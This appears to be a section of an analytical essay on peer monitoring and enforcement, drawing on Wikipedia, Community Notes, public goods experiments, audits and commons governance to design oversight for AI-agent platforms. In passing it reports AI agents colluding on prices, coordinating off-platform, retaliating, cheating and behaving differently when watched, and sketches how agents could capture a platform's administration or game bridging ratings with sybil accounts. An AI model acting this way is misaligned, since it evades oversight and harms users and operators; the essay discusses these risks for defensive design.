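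Moderation was often too slow to guide readers. Half the comments on a typical story appeared within about three hours, and more than 40% of the comments that reached a score of 4 took longer than that to reach it. Moderators dealt with bad comments faster. Half of the comments they pushed down to 0 or below got there within 28 minutes.

Moderators chose which comments to read, and they also left 72% of comments unmoderated. They moderated 59% of comments in the first fifth of a discussion but only 7% in the last fifth. Comments with low scores got less attention too, so an unfair penalty made it less likely that anyone would notice and correct the mistake. When moderators unfairly marked down a comment that had a score of 4, someone reversed the decision 57% of the time, compared with 25% for a comment at −1.

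Lampe and Resnick suggest showing moderators new comments regardless of score until enough moderators have seen them. A platform for AI agents could go further and assign every post to a randomly chosen agent within seconds. The delays and gaps in Slashdot's moderation came mostly from volunteers' limited time, so a platform for agents need not have them.

The high rate of agreement may not recur either if marketing agents moderate each other's posts, since every moderator would be a competitor. Nearly a third of Slashdot's moderators posted no comments during the study, so they had none competing for attention. Users also had to earn karma before they could moderate.

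### How administrators captured Croatian Wikipedia

Slashdot's paid staff could overrule any moderator. Wikipedia leaves much more to its volunteers, and each language edition chooses its own leaders. Administrators can block users, "bureaucrats" appoint and remove administrators, and "checkusers" can see technical data, such as IP addresses, that may reveal whether one person runs several accounts.

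From at least 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators used their powers to spread far-right bias and disinformation on Croatian Wikipedia. For example, its article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by Croatia's fascist regime during the Second World War, called it a "collection and labor camp". When people objected, the group reversed their edits and blocked or banned them.

Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, interviewed 15 people to find out why the Serbian Wikipedia had avoided capture when the similar Croatian edition had not. The Croatian edition's founders became less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second group of administrators took over. For a time, one of them was practically the only active bureaucrat. The group agreed its positions in private chats on Discord and Telegram, then presented them as a consensus.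 Another leader installed friendly administrators and two checkusers, so the people responsible for detecting collusion were taking part in it. One of the checkusers later fabricated technical data to clear himself.

Serbian Wikipedia initially gave administrator rights to anyone who edited for a month, and bureaucrat rights after two months. Its leadership became politically mixed, and no faction gained control. Kharazian and colleagues credit this openness, but the Serbian edition also had more potential editors, and a comparison of two editions can't separate the causes.

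The capture ended only after outsiders intervened. In *Croatian Wikipedia* (2021), a report for Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, Smallbones writes that editors had been complaining since about 2007. By 2020, volunteers had removed many of the administrators, and that November, participants in a discussion open to editors from every edition banned the group's leader from all editions. One participant said the leader had an "army of socks", or fake accounts.

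The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia's servers, then commissioned an assessment from an outside expert and published it in June 2021. The assessment calls the case "project capture" and criticises the "evident failure" of Wikipedia's system of open discussions to resolve it. It also warns that the banned administrators might return under new accounts. The Foundation admitted to Smallbones that it had not adequately understood some of the risks. Smallbones credits the volunteers, who had tried to resolve the case for ten years with little help from the Foundation.

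The main lesson for AI agents is that enforcers should not control who checks them. Editors outside Croatian Wikipedia could act because its administrators had no power over them. Like the validators on Holesky, agents that run a platform need outsiders who can correct them. Those outsiders would have to act much faster than Wikipedia's did, because agents that can exchange thousands of messages in a day could take over a platform long before a complaint procedure designed for volunteers reached a decision.

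The Serbian remedy would be dangerous in a community of AI agents, because a company could register 100 agents, have them do useful work for a month and then take control of the administration. Openness protects a community only if newcomers are different people with different views. Monitoring the platform's own channels may not reveal such a plan, since the Croatian administrators coordinated elsewhere, as did the agents in the OpenAI incident.

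### False flagging

Ordinary users can also turn enforcement against innocent people without first gaining control of it. Most social media platforms let anyone flag a post or account for review. *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (2015) examines a project in which the advocacy group Women, Action & the Media collected reports of harassment. Some people used the group's reporting form to make false accusations against accounts. These "false flaggers" may act alone or in groups and file reports by hand or with a script.

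*Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of deceptive reports. Weaponised reports are meant to harm or intimidate a person. In "swatting", for instance, a caller reports a serious crime so that armed police will confront the victim. Poison reports are meant to harm the platform by making it harder to recognise true reports.

False reports can weaken enforcement even if the platform never punishes an innocent user. Suppose a platform can check 1,000 reports a day and normally receives 100, all of them true. If attackers add 9,900 false reports that look the same, the platform will check only about ten of the true ones and miss the other 90%, even if it judges every report it checks correctly. Giving less weight to reporters with poor records helps only if the attackers can't keep opening new accounts.

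In a survey reported in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), 20 respondents stressed the need to prevent abuse of flagging and wanted platforms to verify that each flag came from a human. That test is useless where every reporter is an AI agent, so the platform would have to identify each agent's owner and limit how many reports each owner can file.

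Some respondents also wanted platforms to hide flaggers' identities from the people they flag. This measure applies to autonomous agents too, and the platform in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations used it. Outsiders can rarely see who flagged a post or why the platform removed it, so it is hard to establish how often coordinated flagging succeeds.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X, makes it harder for one faction to win by numbers alone. Contributors write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes helpful or unhelpful. According to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), contributors need a six-month history on X and a verified phone number. They earn the right to write notes by rating other people's notes, and can lose that right if most of their notes aren't rated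 helpful.

Until March 2022, a majority of raters decided whether a note was helpful. X then introduced a bridging algorithm, which looks for agreement between people with different points of view. Its basic model predicts how a given person will rate a given note:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

The algorithm estimates every term from the ratings alone, so raters don't have to declare their politics. It assigns opposite viewpoint scores to two people who regularly rate the same notes in opposite ways. If only one side likes a note, the model attributes that support mostly to slant. X displays the note only if its helpfulness score is high enough.

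In a simplified example, 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1. Leaving out the first two terms, the model gives these results:

| | Approval among the 80 | Approval among the 20 | Overall approval | Helpfulness | Slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.70 | 0 |

Note A scores higher on a simple count, but note B scores higher under the bridging algorithm. Outsiders can check the real calculation because X publishes the code and data. *Request a Note* (2025) reran the algorithm and got the same status as X for 99.7% of notes. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) links the change of algorithm to a fall in polarisation among raters.

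### Accurate notes that few people see

Community Notes on X seem to be accurate. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, and other work in which notes agreed with professional fact-checkers much more often than they disagreed. But notes have historically appeared only after about 80% of a post's engagement had taken place. For 91% of posts with at least one proposed note, X never displayed any.

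Some of those posts didn't deserve a note, so 91% is not the rate at which the system misses misleading posts. But it does suggest that the system loses many good notes in order to avoid bad ones. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the programme across languages, relays the criticism that bridging may neglect claims that are verifiably false but contentious. A displayed note can also disappear if later ratings lower its score, as *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains. The share of notes rated helpful has broadly declined since May 2024, and *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) warns that note authors may leave if most of their notes are never shown.

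Since July 2025, X has allowed outside users to run AI systems that write notes. The vaccine study predates this change, so its 98% figure doesn't apply to AI-written notes. Writing more notes also does little to ease the main bottleneck, agreement among raters. *Needs More Ratings* describes a project in which AI combines several proposed notes into a "supernote" that more raters might accept.

Bridging doesn't prevent manipulation by people who can pass as members of the other side. In the example above, an attacker could create 20 accounts, have them rate like the smaller group for a while, and then have them approve note A. This would raise that group's approval of the note from 10% to 55% and the note's helpfulness from 0.50 to about 0.73, above note B's. The phone and account-age requirements make such an attack slow and expensive for a person, but a company with many AI agents could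 prepare the accounts in advance at little cost.

For AI agents, bridging would be most useful where owners have opposing interests. If a seller's competitor and the seller's business partner both call an advertisement misleading, that is better evidence than two competitors saying so. But agents with opposing interests may still run on similar models and make the same mistake, which the algorithm would count as broad agreement. Agents could reduce the delay by rating notes almost immediately, but faster ratings won't produce agreement on contentious cases.

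### Do agents on Moltbook correct each other?

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Like Reddit, it has communities for different topics and buttons for voting posts and comments up or down. Most agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that regularly fetches a checklist from Moltbook and follows it.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, searched 39,026 posts for language that tells readers to do something, and found it in 18.4% of them. Replies to these posts were more likely to contain warnings such as "unsafe" or "don't do this". In a second paper on the same data, *Emergent decentralized regulation in a purely synthetic society* (2026), they found that when the amount of such language rose by one standard deviation, the odds of a corrective reply rose by 14%. At that rate, a 10% share of corrective replies would rise to about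 11%. Both papers rely on matching lists of words and phrases, which doesn't separate dangerous instructions from harmless ones.

There is little evidence that the corrections had any effect. Manik and Wang compared the next 5, 10 or 20 contributions of each corrected agent with its other contributions and found no statistically clear change. In 32 discussions, comments typically contained less directive language after the first correction. But Manik and Wang had selected discussions that contained such language before the correction, so some decline was likely even if the correction did nothing.

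Agents also complained about spam. In February, spam from a scheme for creating digital tokens flooded the site and made up 96% of posts on one day. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked at 160 communities that had nothing to do with such tokens. The spam reached 47 of them, and agents complained about it in 21. *MoltNet* concludes that agents "actively enforce" norms.

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Form Without Function*. In 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments, they found no evidence that agents enforced community norms. The comments received only 1,084 downvotes. Downvotes on posts amounted to 0.6% of upvotes, whereas on Reddit downvotes typically make up 10–20% of all votes. The ten accounts that produced the most harmful content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

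The two findings are compatible because Feng and colleagues counted complaints, while Zerhoudi and colleagues counted votes, the only penalty agents could impose. Agents sometimes objected in words but almost never downvoted. The whistleblowers in the DeepMind experiment, by contrast, wanted to stop the cheating but had no tool that could do so.

Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the low rate of voting to the checklist, which for weeks included no step for it. Around 1 March, Moltbook added an instruction to upvote anything an agent enjoyed. The share of comments with upvotes then rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, though the data cover just four days after the change. The missing instruction is therefore at most part of the explanation. Agents also had little reason to care, because Moltbook offered no reward for taking part and spam did them no harm. Agents competing for customers would have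 more reason to penalise each other, fairly or not.

Moltbook's own rules had larger but uneven effects. After it limited what new agents could do on their first day, their average number of actions fell from 33 to 4. They still made 3.6 posts on average, more than the stated limit of three, so the limit can't have applied to everyone. A ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the main community cut such posts by 83%. But other posts declined too, so the share about cryptocurrency fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, and by the end of the month it had risen to over 50%.

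### How much of Moltbook did people direct?

People may be behind much of this activity. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and that some people bypassed Moltbook's checks to run spam campaigns. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed. Another investigation found that people could post as any agent.

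Li tried to separate autonomous agents from human-directed ones by their timing, since an agent on a schedule should post at regular intervals. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% with regular timing as autonomous and the 54.8% with very irregular timing as human-influenced. But irregular timing doesn't prove a person was involved. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active agents were irregular, and many acted less than a minute apart, which suggests scripts that ran in bursts.

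The number of people involved is also uncertain. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that almost every X account linked to an agent controlled only one, and concluded that there were no bot farms. Yet 71% of those X accounts had a default picture and no description, so one person could have created many of them. Li found that four accounts produced 32% of all comments.

This doubt weakens the evidence from warnings and complaints, because an owner may have requested or written them. It matters less for the missing downvotes, since neither the agents nor the people behind them downvoted. It also means removing a spamming agent may achieve little, since its owner can register another with one automated request, an email address and a post on X.

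## What happens when people monitor their colleagues?

Unlike most users of a website, people who work together or share a pasture usually know each other and expect to meet again. They see more of each other's behavior but also have more to lose by punishing it. Economists have studied this trade-off in laboratory games, where they can allow or forbid punishment and compare the results.

### What punishment adds, and what it costs

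In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) had students play a public goods game like the one that researchers later gave to language models. They played in groups of four, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each student had 20 tokens per round, and every token put into the common pool returned 0.4 tokens to each member, which raised the group's total by 0.6. In the rounds with punishment, members then saw what each of the others had contributed and could pay to reduce the others' earnings.

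| Mean contribution (of 20) | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New groups each round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New groups each round, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Players punished others more severely the further those players' contributions fell below the group's average. They did so even when they were unlikely to meet the same person again, which a player interested only in money would never do. Fehr and Gächter think the reason is anger. When they described a free rider to other students, the typical student rated their own anger at 6 on a scale of 1 to 7. In fixed groups, players who were punished after contributing less than the full amount contributed more in the next round 89% of the time.

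Groups that could punish contributed more, but they came out ahead only after several rounds. In the first round, they earned about 40% less than groups that could not punish, because members spent tokens on punishing others and lost even more when they were punished. Groups with fixed membership were ahead from the fourth round and earned about 20% more by the last. Groups whose members changed every round took nine rounds to get ahead and earned about 10% more by the end.

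The design also protected the punishers. Players never learned who had punished them, and the computer shuffled the order of names each round so that nobody could follow one person's behaviour over time.

### Punishing the people who contribute most

Anonymity does not prevent revenge, because players can guess who punished them. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports a similar experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target. In every city, some players engaged in "antisocial punishment", which means punishing people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Players did this more after being punished in the previous round, which suggests that many were taking revenge on the high contributors they suspected of punishing them.

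Contributions varied much more between cities when players could punish. These are eight of the 16:

| City | Mean contribution without punishment | Mean contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In five cities, the option to punish made no statistically significant difference to contributions. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90).

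In Boston, the additional 8.7 tokens contributed were worth 5.2 tokens per member in each round. Each token spent on punishment destroys four in total, so Boston's groups gained overall as long as members spent less than 1.3 tokens each per round. In Athens, members contributed less and also bore the cost of punishment, so they would have been better off without it.

Antisocial punishment was more severe in countries where the rule of law was weak and where more people thought it acceptable to evade taxes or dodge fares. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal punishment works best alongside reliable formal institutions and is a poor substitute for them. Their evidence is a correlation among students in 16 cities, which can't establish cause. But it is consistent with Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, in which peer reports were much more useful when the platform had a verifier.

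### When the punished can strike back

Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, added a stage in which players saw who had punished them and could punish those people in return. Cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did without any punishment.

*Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), the working paper behind that article, reports that fixed groups contributed 3.5 tokens on average without punishment and 8.4 when members could both punish and retaliate. In a single control session where members could punish but not retaliate, fixed groups contributed 14.8. When retaliation was possible, 54% of players in fixed groups contributed nothing in the final round, despite the threat of punishment. These groups earned less than they did without punishment in six of the ten rounds, and groups whose members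 changed each round earned less in nine.

Players struck back after only 25–30% of punishments, but the possibility of retaliation discouraged people from punishing at all. It also made punishment less effective at raising contributions. Only about 30% of players contributed more after being punished, compared with 78–89% in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. One player assigned 77 punishment points to the rest of his group, but their contributions didn't rise, and he then reduced his own.

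Kamei and Tabero (2025) found the same result in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, which tested 336 students, some playing alone and others in teams of three that discussed each decision in a chat. When players could retaliate, punishment brought no statistically clear gain in contributions or earnings for individuals or teams. Retaliation was about as severe against people who punished free riders as against people who punished cooperators. In the chat logs, the only motive that reliably predicted retaliation was emotion, such as anger at losing points.

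A platform can reduce the risk of retaliation by hiding who filed a report, as Ye and Steinhardt's platform did. A platform needs to protect reporters even if AI agents don't feel anger, because the agents in Anthropic's programming experiment retaliated when they mistook each other's work for sabotage.

### Why nobody can easily predict the effect

Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, set out to explain why experiments on punishment get different results. They varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, length and the cost of punishing, and tested 360 combinations with 7,100 people. Punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. But average efficiency fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everybody contributes everything.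 In a second set of games, it fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a difference that could be due to chance.

The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages. In one game from the second set, punishment raised efficiency from 0.63 to 0.81, and in another it reduced efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40. The most important feature by far was whether players could talk to each other, and longer games made punishment more effective only if they could. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that conversation lets a group agree on what it expects and coordinate its punishments. The cost and severity of punishment, which researchers have studied much more, hardly helped to predict the outcome.

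A statistical model trained on the first set of games explained about half the variation in the second. None of 553 human forecasters did as well, and the 53 academics among them did no better than the laypeople. Because neither experts nor laypeople can reliably predict whether peer punishment will help, an operator should test it on its own platform before relying on it. Opening a chat channel is the obvious lesson from the human games, but it is riskier with AI agents, since the sellers in Anthropic's simulated market used theirs to agree on minimum prices.

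Costly punishment seems to sustain cooperation better than criticism alone. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* reports a 40-round game in which contributions kept rising when players could punish. When they could only express disapproval in public, contributions rose at first and then declined. This is consistent with the weak effect of agents' complaints on Moltbook.

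### What happens when punishment is profitable

Many people prefer not to punish when it costs them money. In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, the most common strategy was never to punish, but 72% of the people who followed it said they would have reduced someone's bonus if it had been free. Paying people to punish seems like a natural solution, but it may have a side effect.

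Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, gave one player $20, to keep or to split equally with a second player. A third player could then take $5 or $10 from the first, whatever the first had done. In one experiment with 668 people, some of the punishers received five cents each time they took money:

| | Unpaid punishers | Paid punishers |
|---|---|---|
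| Punished players who kept everything | 51% | 72% |
| Punished players who shared | 8% | 23% |

Paying punishers increased punishment of selfish players by 21 percentage points and of fair players by 15, so selfishness became slightly less attractive financially. Players still shared less often with paid punishers, and the drop came in the first round, before anyone had punished them. Alam and Rai argue that people normally learn from punishment what others consider right, and that payment makes this less clear because the punisher may only want the money.

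In another experiment, the researchers programmed the punisher to penalise every selfish choice and no fair one. Sharing increased over eight rounds, but people who believed the punisher was paid never shared as much as the others. Changing the rules so that the punisher could take money only from players who had kept everything worked better. Sharing increased, and it increased most with paid punishers.

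A verifier that rejects false reports does much the same for a platform that pays its monitors, if agents know about the verifier and trust it. No one has repeated the experiment with LLM agents, which may not care about a monitor's motives. But their owners are people, who may see a platform that pays for accusations as a threat even if their agents follow the rules.

### Cashiers who can see each other

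Punishment in ordinary workplaces is seldom as explicit as in these games. Mas and Moretti (2009), in *Peers at Work*, studied a supermarket chain whose cashiers could let others do the work. Customers join the shortest queue, so when one cashier slows down, the others have more customers to serve. According to Wilson Quarterly's *Speedy Spillovers* (2009), the study covered 394 cashiers in six stores.

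Mas and Moretti used two years of scanner data, which recorded how many items each cashier scanned per second. They compared ten-minute periods before and after colleagues started or finished a shift. When the average speed of a cashier's colleagues increased by 10%, the cashier worked 1.7% faster. Slower workers accounted for most of the gain.

The layout of the checkouts made it possible to test why cashiers worked faster alongside fast colleagues. Cashiers sped up when a fast colleague could see them, but not when the fast colleague was in front of them, facing the other way. If they were simply inspired by fast colleagues, they should have sped up when they could see one. The response was also stronger among people who often worked together. Mas and Moretti conclude that the cause was social pressure, since a slow cashier risks disapproval only from colleagues who notice and whom they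 will meet again.

This is good evidence that observation alone can change behaviour. However, the effect was modest and depended on cashiers caring what their colleagues thought, and the study measured speed rather than honesty. Some AI models also behave differently when they believe someone is watching, as the peer-preservation tests found, but an operator may learn from this only to expect worse behaviour when nobody is watching.

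### Borrowers who guarantee each other's loans

Microfinance lenders, which make small loans to poor borrowers, have tried to give peers a financial reason to watch each other. Under joint liability, borrowers form a group, and if one fails to repay, the others must pay instead. Each member therefore has a reason to keep out unreliable borrowers and to pressure anyone who falls behind.

Giné and Karlan (2014), in *Group versus Individual Liability*, tested whether the shared liability was necessary. They worked with a bank in the Philippines that removed it from randomly selected existing groups. Members still met weekly to make payments, but each was now responsible only for their own loan. After three years, defaults had not increased and the groups had attracted more members. In a second trial, the bank randomly assigned new villages to joint or individual liability. Defaults were again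 no higher under individual liability, although the bank set up fewer groups in the villages assigned to it.

Peer monitoring may never have mattered much, or it may have continued without joint liability because everyone at the weekly meeting could still see who had failed to pay. The trials can't separate these explanations, since no group stopped meeting. In the existing groups, members had also chosen each other while they were still liable for each other's debts.

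Studies in other countries disagree about whether group liability improves repayment. *The Impacts of Microfinance* (Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues, 2015) found no difference in repayment between group and individual loans in Mongolia. *Liability Structure in Small-Scale Finance* (Carpena, Cole and colleagues, 2013) found that borrowers missed fewer payments after an Indian lender switched from individual to group liability. The Philippine result still gives an operator a reason to try publishing each agent's record before making owners pay for violations by other owners' agents. Publishing records might work as well, and it would not penalise owners who had done nothing wrong.

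### Doctors who know of an incompetent colleague

Doctors have a professional duty to report colleagues who are unfit to practise. *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences Related to Impaired and Incompetent Colleagues* (DesRoches et al., 2010) reports a survey answered by 1,891 American doctors. Only 64% fully agreed that doctors should always report such colleagues. In the previous three years, 17% had personally known a colleague who was impaired or incompetent, and 67% of those doctors had reported the colleague to the relevant authority.

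The most common reason for staying silent was believing that someone else was dealing with the problem (19%). Others thought that nothing would happen if they reported it (15%) or feared retribution (12%). The first reason is a hospital example of the second-order free-rider problem, and it limits the value of additional witnesses. If each witness had an independent one-in-three chance of staying silent, three witnesses would all stay silent less than 4% of the time. But if each leaves the reporting to the other two, patients are no safer with three witnesses than with one.

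The true reporting rate may well be lower than 67%, because the figure is based on doctors' own accounts and some may not have wanted to admit they kept silent. It also excludes doctors who didn't realise a colleague was incompetent. Still, about a third of the doctors who did know failed to report it, even though they had a clear duty, expert knowledge and patients at risk.

An operator can address each of the three reasons. It can assign a case to a named agent so that nobody assumes another has reported it, tell reporters what happened to their reports, and hide their identities from the accused. The DeepMind whistleblowers received no response during their run, the same outcome the second group of doctors expected from reporting.

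### Audit firms that reviewed each other

Accountants who audit public companies are supposed to catch misconduct. Until 2002, the American profession largely checked its own work. Every three years, a firm that audited public companies had another firm examine its quality controls and a sample of its audits, and the largest firms reviewed each other.

Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. That same month, Deloitte & Touche completed a peer review of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, and found that Andersen's quality controls gave reasonable assurance of compliance with professional standards. None of the largest accounting firms had ever failed a peer review. Deloitte's review did not cover the Enron audit, and within weeks Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed documents about Enron.

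The system gave each firm reasons to be lenient, so the perfect record may not mean that all the firms were excellent. There were only five large firms by then, and a harsh reviewer could expect similar treatment when it was reviewed. A failing report might also have damaged confidence in the whole profession. These are close to the conditions under which mutual silence is stable.

Peer review had some value in some cases. In *The Credibility of Self-Regulation*, Hilary and Lennox (2005) found that audit firms gained clients after good reviews and lost them after bad ones, so clients apparently learned something from the results. But the largest firms never received a bad review, so the evidence comes from smaller firms. There were many more of these, which gave a reviewer less reason to expect a favour in return.

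The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, passed in July 2002, created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. At most two of the board's five members may be certified accountants. Its inspectors examine the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and they can't expect a firm to inspect them in return. A platform dominated by agents from a few large companies would face the same problem of reciprocal review as the audit profession, and random assignment would not solve it if each company still reviewed the others regularly.

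### Villages that protected their commons

Some communities have made mutual monitoring work for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared pastures, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully for at least a hundred years with others that had failed. Shared resources like these are prone to overuse because each user gets the whole benefit of taking more but bears only part of the damage, as when a herder adds a cow to a common pasture.

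In the successful cases, monitoring was often a by-product of other work. In some Spanish irrigation systems, farmers took turns drawing water from a canal. A farmer near the end of his turn wanted to continue, while the next farmer wanted to start early. Since both were at the canal, each kept the other from cheating without extra effort. The second-order free-rider problem hardly arose, because whoever noticed a violation was also the one losing water.

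Other communities appointed monitors, who were either users themselves or answerable to them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each farmer send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. A local official fined anyone who sent more, and he kept half the money. Payment could have tempted him to make false accusations, as it tempted Alam and Rai's punishers, but anyone could check an accusation by counting the cows.

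Sanctions started small and increased with the seriousness and number of offences. In some Japanese villages, guards on horseback patrolled the common land and could demand cash and saké from people they caught. Ostrom argues that a small penalty is often enough for a first offence. It reminds the offender of the rule and reassures everyone else that violators get caught, so they have less reason to cheat. A heavy penalty for someone who broke a rule in an emergency may only cause resentment. By contrast, every mechanism that Ye and Steinhardt tested permanently removed an agent after its first proven violation.

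Users also needed quick and inexpensive ways to settle disputes, since even honest people interpret the same rule differently. In Valencia, a water court of elected farmers meets on Thursdays and hears cases without lawyers or long written submissions. Ostrom's other conditions included clear limits on who could use the resource, rules suited to local circumstances, a say for users in changing the rules, and a government that respected their right to organise.

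Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) later examined 91 studies in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management* and found good evidence for most of these conditions. But researchers didn't assign the conditions at random, so communities whose members already trusted each other may have found it easier both to create good rules and to preserve their resources.

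### Which conditions AI agents share

Graduated sanctions depend on recognising repeat offenders. A farmer in the village of Törbel couldn't change his identity, and his reputation affected his family and everything he owned there, so a small fine could be a serious warning. Unless the platform ties an AI agent to an owner, the agent can return under another name and have its next offence treated as its first.

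Fear of loss restrained the farmers and cashiers, but it also silenced some of the doctors. An agent that doesn't care about retaliation should, in principle, be more willing to report violations. The OpenAI incident suggests that this isn't enough, since none of the agents involved alerted the company. A violator with the same indifference is also less likely to respond to a warning or a colleague's disapproval. Operators may therefore have to sanction owners, who do have something to lose, and explicitly instruct agents to report.

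A shared interest in the resource is easier to reproduce. Ye and Steinhardt's fishing agents depended on the same stock of fish, but the marketing agents had no stake in each other's honesty. An operator could create such a stake by having agents build on each other's work, so that an agent that accepts a faulty result must repair the damage itself. Like the two farmers at the canal, the agent would then have a reason to check without being rewarded for accusations. This won't help against violations that harm only customers, because no agent would bear the loss.

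Independent judgment is harder to provide among agents. Villagers see different things and have different interests, so a guard who misjudges a case will probably meet someone who disagrees. Agents built on one model may all misread a rule in the same way. People can also share a mistaken norm, as the students who punished high contributors did, but an unreliable agent, unlike a village guard, can be copied a thousand times overnight. On a platform, the owners would need a way to appeal to someone whose judgment doesn't come from the same model.
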